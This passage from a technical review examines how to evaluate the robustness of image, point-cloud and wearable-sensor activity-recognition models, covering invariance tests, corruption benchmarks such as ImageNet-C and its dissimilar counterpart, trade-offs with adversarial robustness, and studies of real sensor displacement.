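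Chiu and colleagues adapted their tests to models by asking whether the distribution of a network's outputs depends on how the input was rotated. They trained two small networks on handwritten digits, one with rotated images. Every three passes through the training data, they ran 1,000 tests at the 5% level, each with 100 images. From about the 30th pass, the tests rejected invariance for the network trained on rotated images around 5% of the time, the rate expected for a perfectly invariant network. This doesn't prove exact invariance, because a test with more images might detect a difference that 100 images miss. The other network's rejection rate didn't clearly settle.

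They also warn against relying on single tests throughout training. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (Pandeva, Forré and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using a network to place imaginary bets on differences between two sets of data, such as a layer's outputs before and after a perturbation. The betting starts with one unit of money. If the two distributions are the same, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the money reaches 20. *Anytime-Valid Tests of Group Invariance through Conformal Prediction* (Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) presents tests of group invariance that also allow continuous checking.

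### From the average transformation to the worst one

A test with random rotations might miss a rotation that changes the data unusually strongly. For distributions, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, proved that the average can't be much smaller than the worst case. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the data, $g\mu$ the distribution after applying $g$ to every data point, and $D$ a distance between distributions. Then

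$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D(\mu, g\mu) \;\le\; \sup_g D(\mu, g\mu) \;\le\; 4\,\mathbb{E}_g\, D(\mu, g\mu),$$

where $\sup_g$ means the largest value over the group. The group must be compact, $g$ must be uniform over it, and applying the same transformation to two distributions must leave the distance between them unchanged.

The left-hand inequality holds because an average can't exceed the maximum. For the other, write $\Delta(g)$ for $D(\mu, g\mu)$ and let $g^*$ be the worst transformation. Applying $g^*$ is the same as applying $g^*$, then $g$, then the inverse of $g$. The conditions on $D$ imply that the distances for successive steps add up to at least the total, and that $g$ and its inverse have the same distance, so

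$$\Delta(g^*) \le \Delta(g) + \Delta(gg^*).$$

Therefore, for every $g$, at least one of the two terms on the right is at least half of $\Delta(g^*)$. If $g$ is uniform, $gg^*$ is too, so a random transformation has at least a 50% chance of reaching half the maximum. The average is therefore at least a quarter of the maximum.

This is useful because finding the worst transformation exactly can be computationally intractable, while drawing random ones is easy. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* extends the approach to several standard distances and calculates how much data each requires. Testing invariance under one specific rotation or reflection may take even less computation. *Testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) compares the data before and after the transformation along a single random direction. Under a condition that rules out very heavy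 tails, almost every direction will reveal any difference that exists, given enough data.

The factor of 4 doesn't carry over to accuracy. Suppose all the phones in a dataset have the same orientation, and a model is always wrong after 1% of rotations and always right after the rest. Its average error over random rotations is 1%, but its error under the worst rotation is 100%, a hundred times as much. The theorem doesn't apply because a difference in accuracy violates its last condition, since applying the same rotation to two sets of data can change the model's accuracy on one and not on the other. Worst-case accuracy over orbits fits the theorem even less, because it allows a different rotation for every window, while the theorem applies one transformation to the whole distribution.

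## Generic corruption benchmarks, and gains that stay within the tested family

A model can be invariant to every rotation and still fail when the readings are noisy or a channel is missing. Generic corruption benchmarks can reveal these failures.

### ImageNet-C and its error score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, which later benchmarks for other kinds of data imitate. They distorted ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways:

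- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 distorted copies of the validation set.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an older network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the model's corruption error is

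$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Suppose AlexNet's error rates on one corruption are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and a newer network's are 35%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 85%. The rates add up to 375 for AlexNet and 300 for the newer network, so the newer network's corruption error is 300/375, or 80%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the network's corruption errors over all 15 corruptions.

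A low mCE can reflect a low error rate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative score, which first subtracts each network's clean error from each of its five error rates. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, and the newer ResNet-50's is 23.9%. If the invented figures above belonged to these two networks, the relative score would be $(300 - 119.5)/(375 - 217.5)$, or about 115%. ResNet-50 would make fewer errors at every severity, but corruption would raise its error rate by more. The measured scores follow the same pattern: ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

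The reference network also determines how much each corruption counts. Lowering a model's average error on a corruption by 5 points lowers its corruption error by 10 points if AlexNet's average error is 50%, but by 5.6 points if AlexNet's is 90%.

### How this differs from a matched test

| | Matched test | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the perturbations | The evaluator, from the model's claimed invariances | The benchmark's makers, for all models |
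| Do they form a group? | Usually | No |
| What a good score means | The model stays accurate under the stated changes | The model makes few errors on average across 15 kinds of damage |

Most corruptions can't belong to a group because they can't be undone. For example, a blur that averages each reading with the next, wrapping round at the end, turns both $(1, 3, 1, 3)$ and $(3, 1, 3, 1)$ into $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, so you can't tell from the result which window it came from.

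Exact invariance to such a corruption is also undesirable. If one round of blurring never changed a model's output, a thousand rounds wouldn't either, even though they turn almost any picture a flat grey. Robustness to blur is therefore a matter of degree, and a model's score can't be proved in advance. The choice of severities affects every model's score, whereas in a matched test it doesn't affect the score of an exactly invariant model.

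Hendrycks and Dietterich expected improvements on ImageNet-C to indicate general robustness, because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. To keep the results interpretable in this way, they asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions. They allowed training on other distortions and supplied four extra corruptions for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

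### Point clouds and sensors

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) adapted the format to the ModelNet40 objects, creating ModelNet40-C. It also has 15 corruptions with five versions each, so the 2,468 objects in the ordinary test set become 185,100 corrupted ones. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) lists the corruptions as five changes of shape or position, five changes in the density of points, and five kinds of noise. For two of the density corruptions, occlusion and lidar (the partial view of a laser scanner), severity is hard to define, so the five versions are five viewing angles.

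ModelNet-C is a different benchmark from ModelNet40-C, despite the similar name. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) built it from seven corruptions and prohibits similar operations in training. It includes small rotations but excludes arbitrary ones. Its mean corruption error (mCE) is measured relative to DGCNN, which therefore scores 1 by definition, as *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2023) explains. The two benchmarks' scores aren't interchangeable. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) uses mCE for ModelNet-C but a plain average error rate for ModelNet40-C.

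Chowdhury and colleagues tested their ten architectures on ModelNet40-C's corruptions, using ten of the 40 categories and DGCNN as the reference. The rotation-invariant network RIConv++ had the best mean corruption error (mCE), 0.950, or about 5% below the reference. It also had the highest accuracy on the rotation corruption, 90.0%, against 88.5% for the best standard network trained with their invariance penalty. Built-in rotation invariance went with better general robustness here, but the advantage was far smaller than in matched rotation tests, where it was tens of points.

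The penalty's effect varied greatly between corruptions, which a single average would hide. It raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 points on lidar and 10.5 on occlusion, both of which remove part of an object's surface. Accuracy on rotation fell by 1.3 points, from 82.0%, and accuracy on Gaussian noise didn't improve either. Training had included both perturbations, and the networks already handled them well. DGCNN's overall mCE got worse.

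Accuracy gains can also depend on the type and strength of the corruption. In *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026), a revised network raised ModelNet40 accuracy from 51.3% to 60.7% under the strongest occlusion, but only from 90.8% to 92.9% under Gaussian noise.

Recent sensor studies tend to devise their own distortions. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) tests noise and missing data, and lists drift, clipping, calibration errors and clock misalignment as untested. *CARE* (2025), which recognises activities from sensors around a home, trains on clean data. Its tests replace some events with default values such as "OFF", or move the sensors' recorded positions. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) trains on sensors at 15 places on the body and withholds most of them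 during testing. That model did better with the few remaining sensors than one trained on those sensors alone, so training on more sensor positions helped even when most of them were missing from the test.

*Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation*, an entry to a 2025 activity-recognition contest, takes the opposite approach and deliberately adds training noise that resembles the noise in the test. Without that augmentation, its score fell by 1.1 points. This is a sensible way to win a contest with known noise, but the score doesn't show how well the model would handle unknown noise.

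### Similar augmentations and dissimilar corruptions

Prohibiting training on the test corruptions may not be enough, because training on similar ones can have the same effect. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. None of their training schemes included motion blur, but those that overlaid shifted or otherwise moved copies of an image, which can look like a blur, greatly reduced errors on motion-blurred images. Changing colours didn't help.

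They then measured similarity as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the values in its last hidden layer for image $x$.
2. Describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it causes, $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$.
3. Average this description over random instances of a corruption, such as different draws of noise.
4. Draw many transformations from an augmentation scheme, and find the one closest to that average.

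The distance in step 4 is the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is the set of sampled augmentations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. They used 100 images, 100 instances of each corruption and 100,000 augmentations.

Taking the closest augmentation makes sense, even though the average one would describe the scheme better, because a network can learn from rare examples. A scheme therefore needs to come close to a corruption only occasionally. In a test that mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

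Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 subsets of nine simple augmentations to check whether distance predicts error. Smaller distances went with lower errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, though brightness was an exception. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, is close to the noise corruptions and, less obviously, to frosted-glass blur, probably because that blur shuffles nearby pixels.

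They then built a new benchmark, ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ ("C-bar"), with ten corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They chose the ten from 30 new corruptions as the least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same average error on both benchmarks. They also fixed the selection method before looking at results for the augmentations they meant to test, so they couldn't pick corruptions that made those augmentations look bad.

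All figures below are for ResNet-50. The first two columns of numbers give error rates in percent, and the last two give the error with ordinary training minus each of those rates.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of standard edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
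| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures in altered styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of several edits) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise learned to be difficult) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (edits inside a network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new set Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its improvement, while AugMix kept about 60%. ImageNet-C alone could not have shown which of them had learned something more general.

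Even the average over the new set's ten corruptions depends on which ones are included. AugMix lowered the error on "blue sample noise" from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Without blue sample noise and checkerboards, Patch Gaussian's average error would be 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network. Mintun and colleagues note that blue sample noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, so their measure may have misclassified it as dissimilar. If so, the table overstates how well some of these methods generalise.

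Every method still beat ordinary training, and the broader ones generally kept more of their improvement. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't mainly rely on augmentation. Three did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, including a transformer whose error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. One did about as well, and one did 1.1 points worse. The new corruptions were therefore not simply harder, so dissimilarity is the more likely reason for the augmented models' losses.

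They recommend splitting corruptions like any other data, using some kinds for development and others for the final test. By their measure, the four extra corruptions that came with ImageNet-C are a poor choice for development because they are too similar to the original 15.

### Newer results

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mCE on both benchmarks for a new training method that favours the parts of a network whose values change least under corruption. Lower mCE is better, and all figures are percentages.

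| Model or training | ImageNet-C, before and after | ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| VGG19 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |
| WideResNet-50 | 71.7 → 68.5 | 74.4 → 73.9 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| Mixup (blends of two images) | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |

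Across ten of their comparisons, including these six, the average improvement was 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 0.9 on the dissimilar set, so about a quarter of it carried over. Four of the ten got slightly worse on the dissimilar set, but VGG19 was a clear exception, improving more there than on ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues summarise each comparison by averaging four corrupted benchmarks, and AugMix improved by 2.5 points on that average even though it got worse on ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$.

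The same table is evidence against a pessimistic reading of the 2021 results. Before the new method was applied, AugMix's mCE was 3.9 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's on ImageNet-C and 4.6 points lower on the dissimilar set. Mixup's was 5.0 and 8.0 points lower. If those networks are also ResNet-50s, as their clean accuracy suggests, both augmentations helped at least as much on the dissimilar corruptions as on ImageNet-C. How much an augmentation generalises evidently also depends on the training recipe.

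Robustness gains can also be limited to the categories that a model saw transformed in training. In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) first trained networks on one transformation at a time. The networks became robust to that transformation but mostly not to others, though training on blur helped slightly with noise. They then transformed only some categories during training and tested robustness on the rest. Robustness to blur spread to the other categories as they transformed more categories, but robustness to rotations of faces hardly spread at all.

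When they transformed very few categories, accuracy on those was close to 100%, because the network had learned to use the transformation as a clue to the category. Similarly, if a designer rotated only the walking windows of phone data in training, a model might learn that an unusual orientation means walking.

### Does one kind of robustness cost another?

Some researchers have found that invariance can make a model more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker calculates to cause an error. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) explain how with a simple example in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. One class is a signal with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the other is the same signal with −1 in place of the 1.

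An ordinary linear classifier can look only at the position that matters, so an attacker has to change that reading by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier that separates the classes after any circular shift does best to weigh all positions equally. It then uses only the sum, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. In a window of 128 readings, subtracting just 1/128 from each reading brings the sum to 0. The overall size of this change is

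$$\sqrt{128 \times (1/128)^2} = 1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09,$$

less than a tenth of what the ordinary classifier can withstand. For a sensor, the change would be a constant offset of 0.008, and a matched test of shifts would never include it.

Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide convolutional networks with two training examples, and found the same effect in real networks. In their best-controlled experiment, they widened the circular padding of an otherwise identical network for handwritten digits. Consistency under shifts rose from 18% to 98%, and adversarial robustness fell. They also found that AlexNet, which is less shift-invariant than newer networks, is more robust to attacks, but it also differs from them in many other ways.

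Their own synthetic data include a case in which shift invariance helps. They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest successful attack, so larger numbers are better. With 50 random signals per class, the average was 0.113 for an ordinary network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. With sine and cosine waves, the shift-invariant network was more robust, at 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the ordinary one. A shifted sine wave is a combination of the original sine and cosine, so shifting adds no new directions to the data, while shifting a random signal adds many. Walking produces a repeating signal, which is closer to the sine and cosine case, so the random-signal result is weak evidence that shift invariance would reduce robustness in activity recognition.

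Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, proved that in one theoretical setting a classifier can't have both very high accuracy after random rotations and very high accuracy under attack. The data in this setting have one feature that is hard to attack but sometimes wrong, and many weak features that together are nearly always right. The most accurate classifier has to use the weak features, but an attacker can reverse their combined prediction by changing each one slightly.

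They also trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Training | Clean images | Rotated images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| On rotated images | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| On attacked images | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| On attacked images, then on rotated ones | 85.5 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| On images both rotated and attacked | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
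| On both, with gradually stronger changes | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |

Training on rotations after training on attacks erased all resistance to attacks. Training on both at once preserved some robustness to each but lowered clean accuracy by 38 points. Gradually increasing the difficulty improved all three scores over those in the fifth row, so at least part of the conflict comes from the training procedure.

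Other studies have found conflicts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) had already proved a similar trade-off for a different artificial task. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), the best combined training method did worse than specialised models in all but one setting.

But invariance and resistance to attacks can improve together. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) introduced a downsampling method to make adversarial training more reliable, and the method also improved consistency under shifts more than methods designed for shift consistency. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks, the kind of attack their design matches.

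Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, suggest that how a network achieves invariance matters. Many networks take a maximum over the group, which discards more than the group's effect. They replaced the maximum with a function that removes only that effect, and the resulting networks were more accurate and resisted attacks that exploit excessive invariance. A loss of clean accuracy may likewise come from a side effect of the design. In the alias-free network of Michaeli and colleagues, the largest loss came from changing the normalisation layer, before the step that made the network shift-invariant.

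Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, argue that equivariance improves adversarial robustness, but their results are mixed. Of the five designs they compared, a network with added rotation- and scale-equivariant branches best resisted attacks on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then applied the mildest attack to images with the types of corruption used in ImageNet-C. The network with both branches classified only 3.0% of these images correctly, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for a network with only the rotation branch. The other two equivariant designs also did worse than the ordinary network.

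These findings show that a model's rank can change with the kind of perturbation, so an evaluator can't infer robustness to one kind from robustness to another. They don't establish that invariance makes models fragile in general.

### Held-out perturbations for sensors

An evaluator could supplement Maruyama's tests with held-out perturbations, which lie outside the family that a model was designed for or trained on. Six are easy to simulate on UCI-HAR. The levels below are illustrative, and the gyroscope needs separate levels for offset, clipping and noise.

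| Perturbation | What the evaluator does | Possible levels for the accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Time warping | Speeds the movement up or slows it down | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Offset | Adds a constant to each axis | 0.02 g, 0.05 g, 0.1 g |
| Clipping | Cuts off readings beyond a limit | 2 g, 1.75 g, 1.5 g |
| Noise | Adds independent random values | 0.01 g, 0.03 g, 0.1 g |
| Missing channels | Removes one axis, then a whole sensor | One axis, three axes |
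| Sampling rate | Takes fewer readings per second | 25, 20 or 12.5 instead of 50 |

Simulating a change of pace requires rescaling some of a recording's signals as well as stretching or squeezing it in time. If someone makes the same movements 10% faster, angular velocity rises by 10% and body acceleration by 21% (because $1.1^2 = 1.21$), while gravity stays the same. The evaluator should therefore warp body acceleration and gravity separately, rescale the body acceleration, and add the two together again.

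A change of sampling rate is a different test depending on whether the program is given the new rate. If it is, it can interpolate the signal back to 50 readings per second, and only fast detail disappears. If it isn't, 128 readings at 25 per second cover 5.12 seconds instead of 2.56, and every movement appears to happen twice as fast.

Missing channels are a particularly useful test of rotation-invariant models. The reading $(3, 4, 12)$ has length 13, but only 5 without its third axis. A quarter turn about the first axis changes the reading to $(3, -12, 4)$, whose length without the third axis is about 12.4, so length is no longer invariant to rotation when that axis is missing. The evaluator also has to state what replaces the missing values, since zeros and a repeat of the last reading may have different effects.

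The test could then go as follows:

1. List what each model is invariant to and what its training data included. Noise, for example, is not a held-out perturbation for the contest entry that trained on noise like the test's.
2. Remove any perturbation that could change the right answer.
3. Choose the levels with a reference network that isn't part of the comparison, using volunteers from the training data. Following Mintun and colleagues, adjust the levels until the network's average error is the same on the held-out set as on the matched one.
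4. With the same network, measure how close each held-out perturbation comes to the shifts, gains and rotations in the matched test.
5. Use some of the perturbations during development and keep the others for the final test.
6. Publish the code, levels, random seeds and choice of scores before running any of the compared models on the final set.
7. Report a separate score for every perturbation, next to the clean and matched scores.

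Step 4 can reveal unexpected similarities. Suppose a phone at rest reads $(0, 0, 1)$ in units of g. An offset of 0.1 g on the first axis gives $(0.1, 0, 1)$, which has length 1.005 and points 5.7 degrees away from the original. This is nearly a small rotation, so a rotation-invariant model should handle it well. The same offset on the third axis gives a vector of length 1.1, which no rotation can produce. The evaluator should therefore report offsets along gravity and across it separately.

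The scores show how much of a model's advantage carries over. If an invariant model beats an ordinary one by 30 points on the matched test and by 6 points on the held-out one, it has kept a fifth of its lead. Step 3 matters because this fraction means little if one test is so severe that the ordinary model can only guess, as in Maruyama's tests. With only six perturbations, the average also depends heavily on which ones the evaluator included, much as two corruptions out of ten determined whether Patch Gaussian appeared to help.

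### In defence of matched tests

A matched test can still be fair. If a designer claims only that turning the phone doesn't change a model's output, rotating the test windows is the right way to check that claim, and results on noise or clipping don't test it. An evaluator who knows that rotation is the main problem in a particular use learns more from a matched test than from an average over 15 mostly irrelevant corruptions.

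A generic benchmark can miss a model's most important failure. ModelNet-C, for example, rotates objects only by small angles, so it would not reveal how badly PointNet does on unfamiliar rotations.

A generic benchmark also doesn't stay independent of the models it tests. Once its corruptions are public, designers can choose augmentations that resemble them, as Patch Gaussian resembles ImageNet-C's noise, even if nobody intends to exploit the benchmark. The score then has the same limitation as a matched score, but the limitation is harder to notice because the benchmark still looks general. The changes covered by a matched test are at least explicit, but its results become misleading when a paper uses them to call a model robust without specifying which changes it is robust to.

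## Comparison with real changes of wearer, device and placement

Maruyama's shifts, gains and rotations are synthetic, because a program applies them to finished recordings. In real use, the data change when a different person wears the phone, or when the wearer replaces it or carries it in a different place. Scores on the synthetic tests help a designer choose a model only if the models that score well also perform well after these real changes.

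### What a moved sensor measures

Banos, Toth and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with the Effects of Sensor Displacement in Wearable Activity Recognition*, describe a displacement as a rotation combined with a translation: the sensor turns, and it also moves to another point on the body. A rotation test covers only the turn. The translation matters because different points on a moving limb accelerate differently. If $p$ and $q$ are two points on a rigid body part, $r$ is the arrow from $p$ to $q$, $\omega$ is the angular velocity and $\alpha$ is its rate of change, then

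$$a_q = a_p + \alpha \times r + \omega \times (\omega \times r).$$

If someone holds a forearm level and swings it sideways about the elbow at a steady 4 radians per second, a sensor 10 cm from the elbow accelerates towards the elbow at $4^2 \times 0.1 = 1.6$ m/s², and a sensor 25 cm away at 4 m/s². Gravity adds 9.8 m/s² at a right angle, so the readings have lengths of about 9.9 and 10.6 m/s². No rotation can turn one into the other, because rotations preserve length. A gain of 1.07 would match the lengths, but it would also raise a resting arm's reading from 9.8 to 10.4, although the correct reading at rest is 9.8 at both points.

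The gyroscope is less sensitive to moves within one body part, since all points on a rigid body part turn at the same rate. But moving the sensor past a joint can change its signal in ways that rotations and gains can't reproduce. If the wearer bends an elbow and keeps the upper arm still, a gyroscope on the forearm registers the movement and one on the upper arm reads zero. Applying a rotation or gain to zero still gives zero, so neither can turn the upper arm's signal into the forearm's.

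No fixed correction would work for every activity either. Banos and colleagues expect a sensor to measure more acceleration at the wrist than on the upper arm during running, but possibly less during push-ups. *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) proposes moving and turning virtual sensors on a simulated body, because randomly rotating a signal doesn't account for how people can attach a sensor. The paper uses these simulations for training, but they could also make a synthetic test more realistic.

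### Ideal, self-placed and displaced sensors

Banos and colleagues recorded real displacements in a dataset called REALDISP. Seventeen volunteers did up to 33 fitness exercises with nine sensors, one on the back and two on each limb. There are three kinds of recording:

- Ideal: an instructor put every sensor in its intended place.
- Self-placed: the volunteers attached three of the nine sensors themselves, knowing only which body part each belonged on.
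- Induced: the instructor deliberately turned and moved four to seven sensors. Only three volunteers took part.

They trained simple classifiers on the ideal acceleration data and tested them on ideal, self-placed and induced-displacement data. With a single sensor, the best classifier was over 90% accurate on ideal data for ten activities. On self-placed data, its accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when it used only each axis's average, and by about 25 when it also used features such as the spread and the extremes. None of their single-sensor classifiers exceeded 65% accuracy on self-placed data or 50% on induced displacements, for any set of activities.

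These drops in score probably overstate the effect of displacement. The ideal-placement scores come from random splits, so the training and test data included windows from the same people and the same session. The volunteers recorded the self-placed data in a separate session, so those scores also reflect any change in how they did the exercises.

Using all nine sensors helped considerably. When Banos and colleagues combined weighted votes from separate classifiers for each sensor, accuracy on all 33 activities was close to 90% even though wearers had placed some sensors themselves. Six of the nine sensors were still in their intended places, and their votes could outweigh those of the misplaced ones. Combining sensors can therefore make a system more robust to displacement without making any single classifier invariant, but this isn't possible with only one phone.

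### Changing one thing at a time

Khaked, Oishi and colleagues (2025), in *In Shift and In Variance*, separated the influences that REALDISP mixes. Their 16 volunteers walked on a treadmill and made a salad while wearing five devices. They wore an Empatica wristband, an upright Bluesense sensor and a second Bluesense sensor turned by 45 degrees on the right wrist, and one upright device of each type on the left. Because the devices recorded the same movements simultaneously, differences in behaviour couldn't affect the comparison.

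The task was to tell walking from not walking, using acceleration alone. For each comparison, Khaked and colleagues kept the test device the same and changed the device that supplied the training data. They also left the tested person out of training. All three of their networks scored about 0.86 in F1 when the training and test devices matched. The drops from that level were as follows:

| What differed between training and test | Result |
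|---|---|
| Orientation, trained on the turned sensor | No significant drop; F1 stayed above 0.81 |
| Orientation, trained on the upright sensor | F1 below 0.80 for one network and below 0.75 for the other two |
| Wrist, Empatica | Average drop of 0.12 |
| Wrist, Bluesense | Average drop of 0.45 |
| Device, trained on Empatica | Average drop of 0.17 |
| Device, trained on Bluesense | Average drop of 0.35 |

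Changing the orientation did the least harm, but the experiment included only one 45-degree turn about one axis. Only 2.5% of Haar-uniform rotations are that small, so Maruyama's rotation test provides little evidence about such a turn. The 45-degree result also shows little about a phone that is upside down. Turning by 45 degrees and turning back are equally large rotations, but the two orientation rows differ, so the angle alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a network loses.

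Khaked and colleagues attribute the larger drop in the device results to fast detail missing from the Empatica recordings, which have 64 readings a second compared with Bluesense's 100. Gain error is an unlikely cause of a fall from 0.86 to about 0.5, because measured gain errors are at most about 10%.

Invariance may help with the change of wrist. When people walk, their arms make roughly mirror-image movements half a stride apart. CatEquiv is invariant to reflections and circular shifts, so it might lose less accuracy here than the three networks did, but Khaked and colleagues didn't test any invariant model. They also couldn't fully explain why the same change of wrist was so much more harmful with one device than with the other.

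Differences between people could matter as much as differences in hardware. In one comparison, the networks scored only about 0.4 on three volunteers, all of whom had held the treadmill's rails. Holding a rail nearly stops the arm from swinging but leaves gravity at full strength, so a gain, which scales both, can't imitate it.

Khaked and colleagues also trained the networks on a single forearm sensor from REALDISP. With ideal training and test data, F1 averaged 0.76 for the right arm and 0.78 for the left. With self-placed training data and ideal test data, it fell to 0.44 and 0.55. Training on ideal data and testing on self-placed data, the combination a designer is most likely to face, gave the worst results. Training on self-placed data did better on self-placed tests, presumably because the networks had learned from many real placements.

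They found that F1 usually fell as the statistical distance between the training and test data grew. A designer can use this distance as a warning that a change will be harmful, but not to choose between models, because it depends only on the data and so is the same for every model.

Synthetic and real changes can be roughly compared only for sensor orientation. Khaked and colleagues cite a study in which rotating test data from six datasets by 45 degrees in software lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points. In their own earlier work, they found an average difference of 2 points between two real sensors set 45 degrees apart. The figures are compatible, but they come from different people and networks.

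### Specialised training methods

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *HAROOD*, built a benchmark from six existing datasets, including UCI-HAR, to test how well models handle new people, sensor positions, datasets and times. Two of the six record muscle signals or stress instead of ordinary activities. For each kind of change, they divided the data into groups, such as one group per sensor position, then trained models on all groups but one and tested them on the one left out. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data, with 15 alternatives, using both a convolutional network and a transformer.

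Two of the alternatives, LAG and DDLearn, were designed for activity recognition. Accuracy on four of the tests was as follows, in percent:

| What was new | Network | Ordinary training | Best of all 16 | LAG | DDLearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (UCI-HAR) | Convolutional | 91.6 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| People (UCI-HAR) | Transformer | 94.0 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 88.6 |
| Position (DSADS) | Convolutional | 30.6 | 30.6 | 18.6 | 23.5 |
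| Position (DSADS) | Transformer | 41.0 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 40.9 |
| Dataset | Convolutional | 35.1 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Dataset | Transformer | 36.4 | 36.4 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| Time (PAMAP2) | Convolutional | 89.2 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Time (PAMAP2) | Transformer | 89.7 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 84.7 |

The specialised methods don't reliably beat ordinary training, and in two of the eight rows none of them does. The "best" column overstates the alternatives' advantage, because a different method wins in nearly every row and a designer couldn't know in advance which one to use. Over all the tests, a better-tuned version of ordinary training ranked first of the 16 with the convolutional network and 14th with the transformer. LAG ranked 12th and third, respectively.

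The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. Lu and colleagues normally chose settings such as the learning rate using data from the training groups. When they used the test data instead, which a designer can't do in practice, the convolutional network's score on a new dataset with ordinary training rose from 35.1% to 45.1%. This gain was larger than any of the 15 alternative methods achieved with the same network and dataset.

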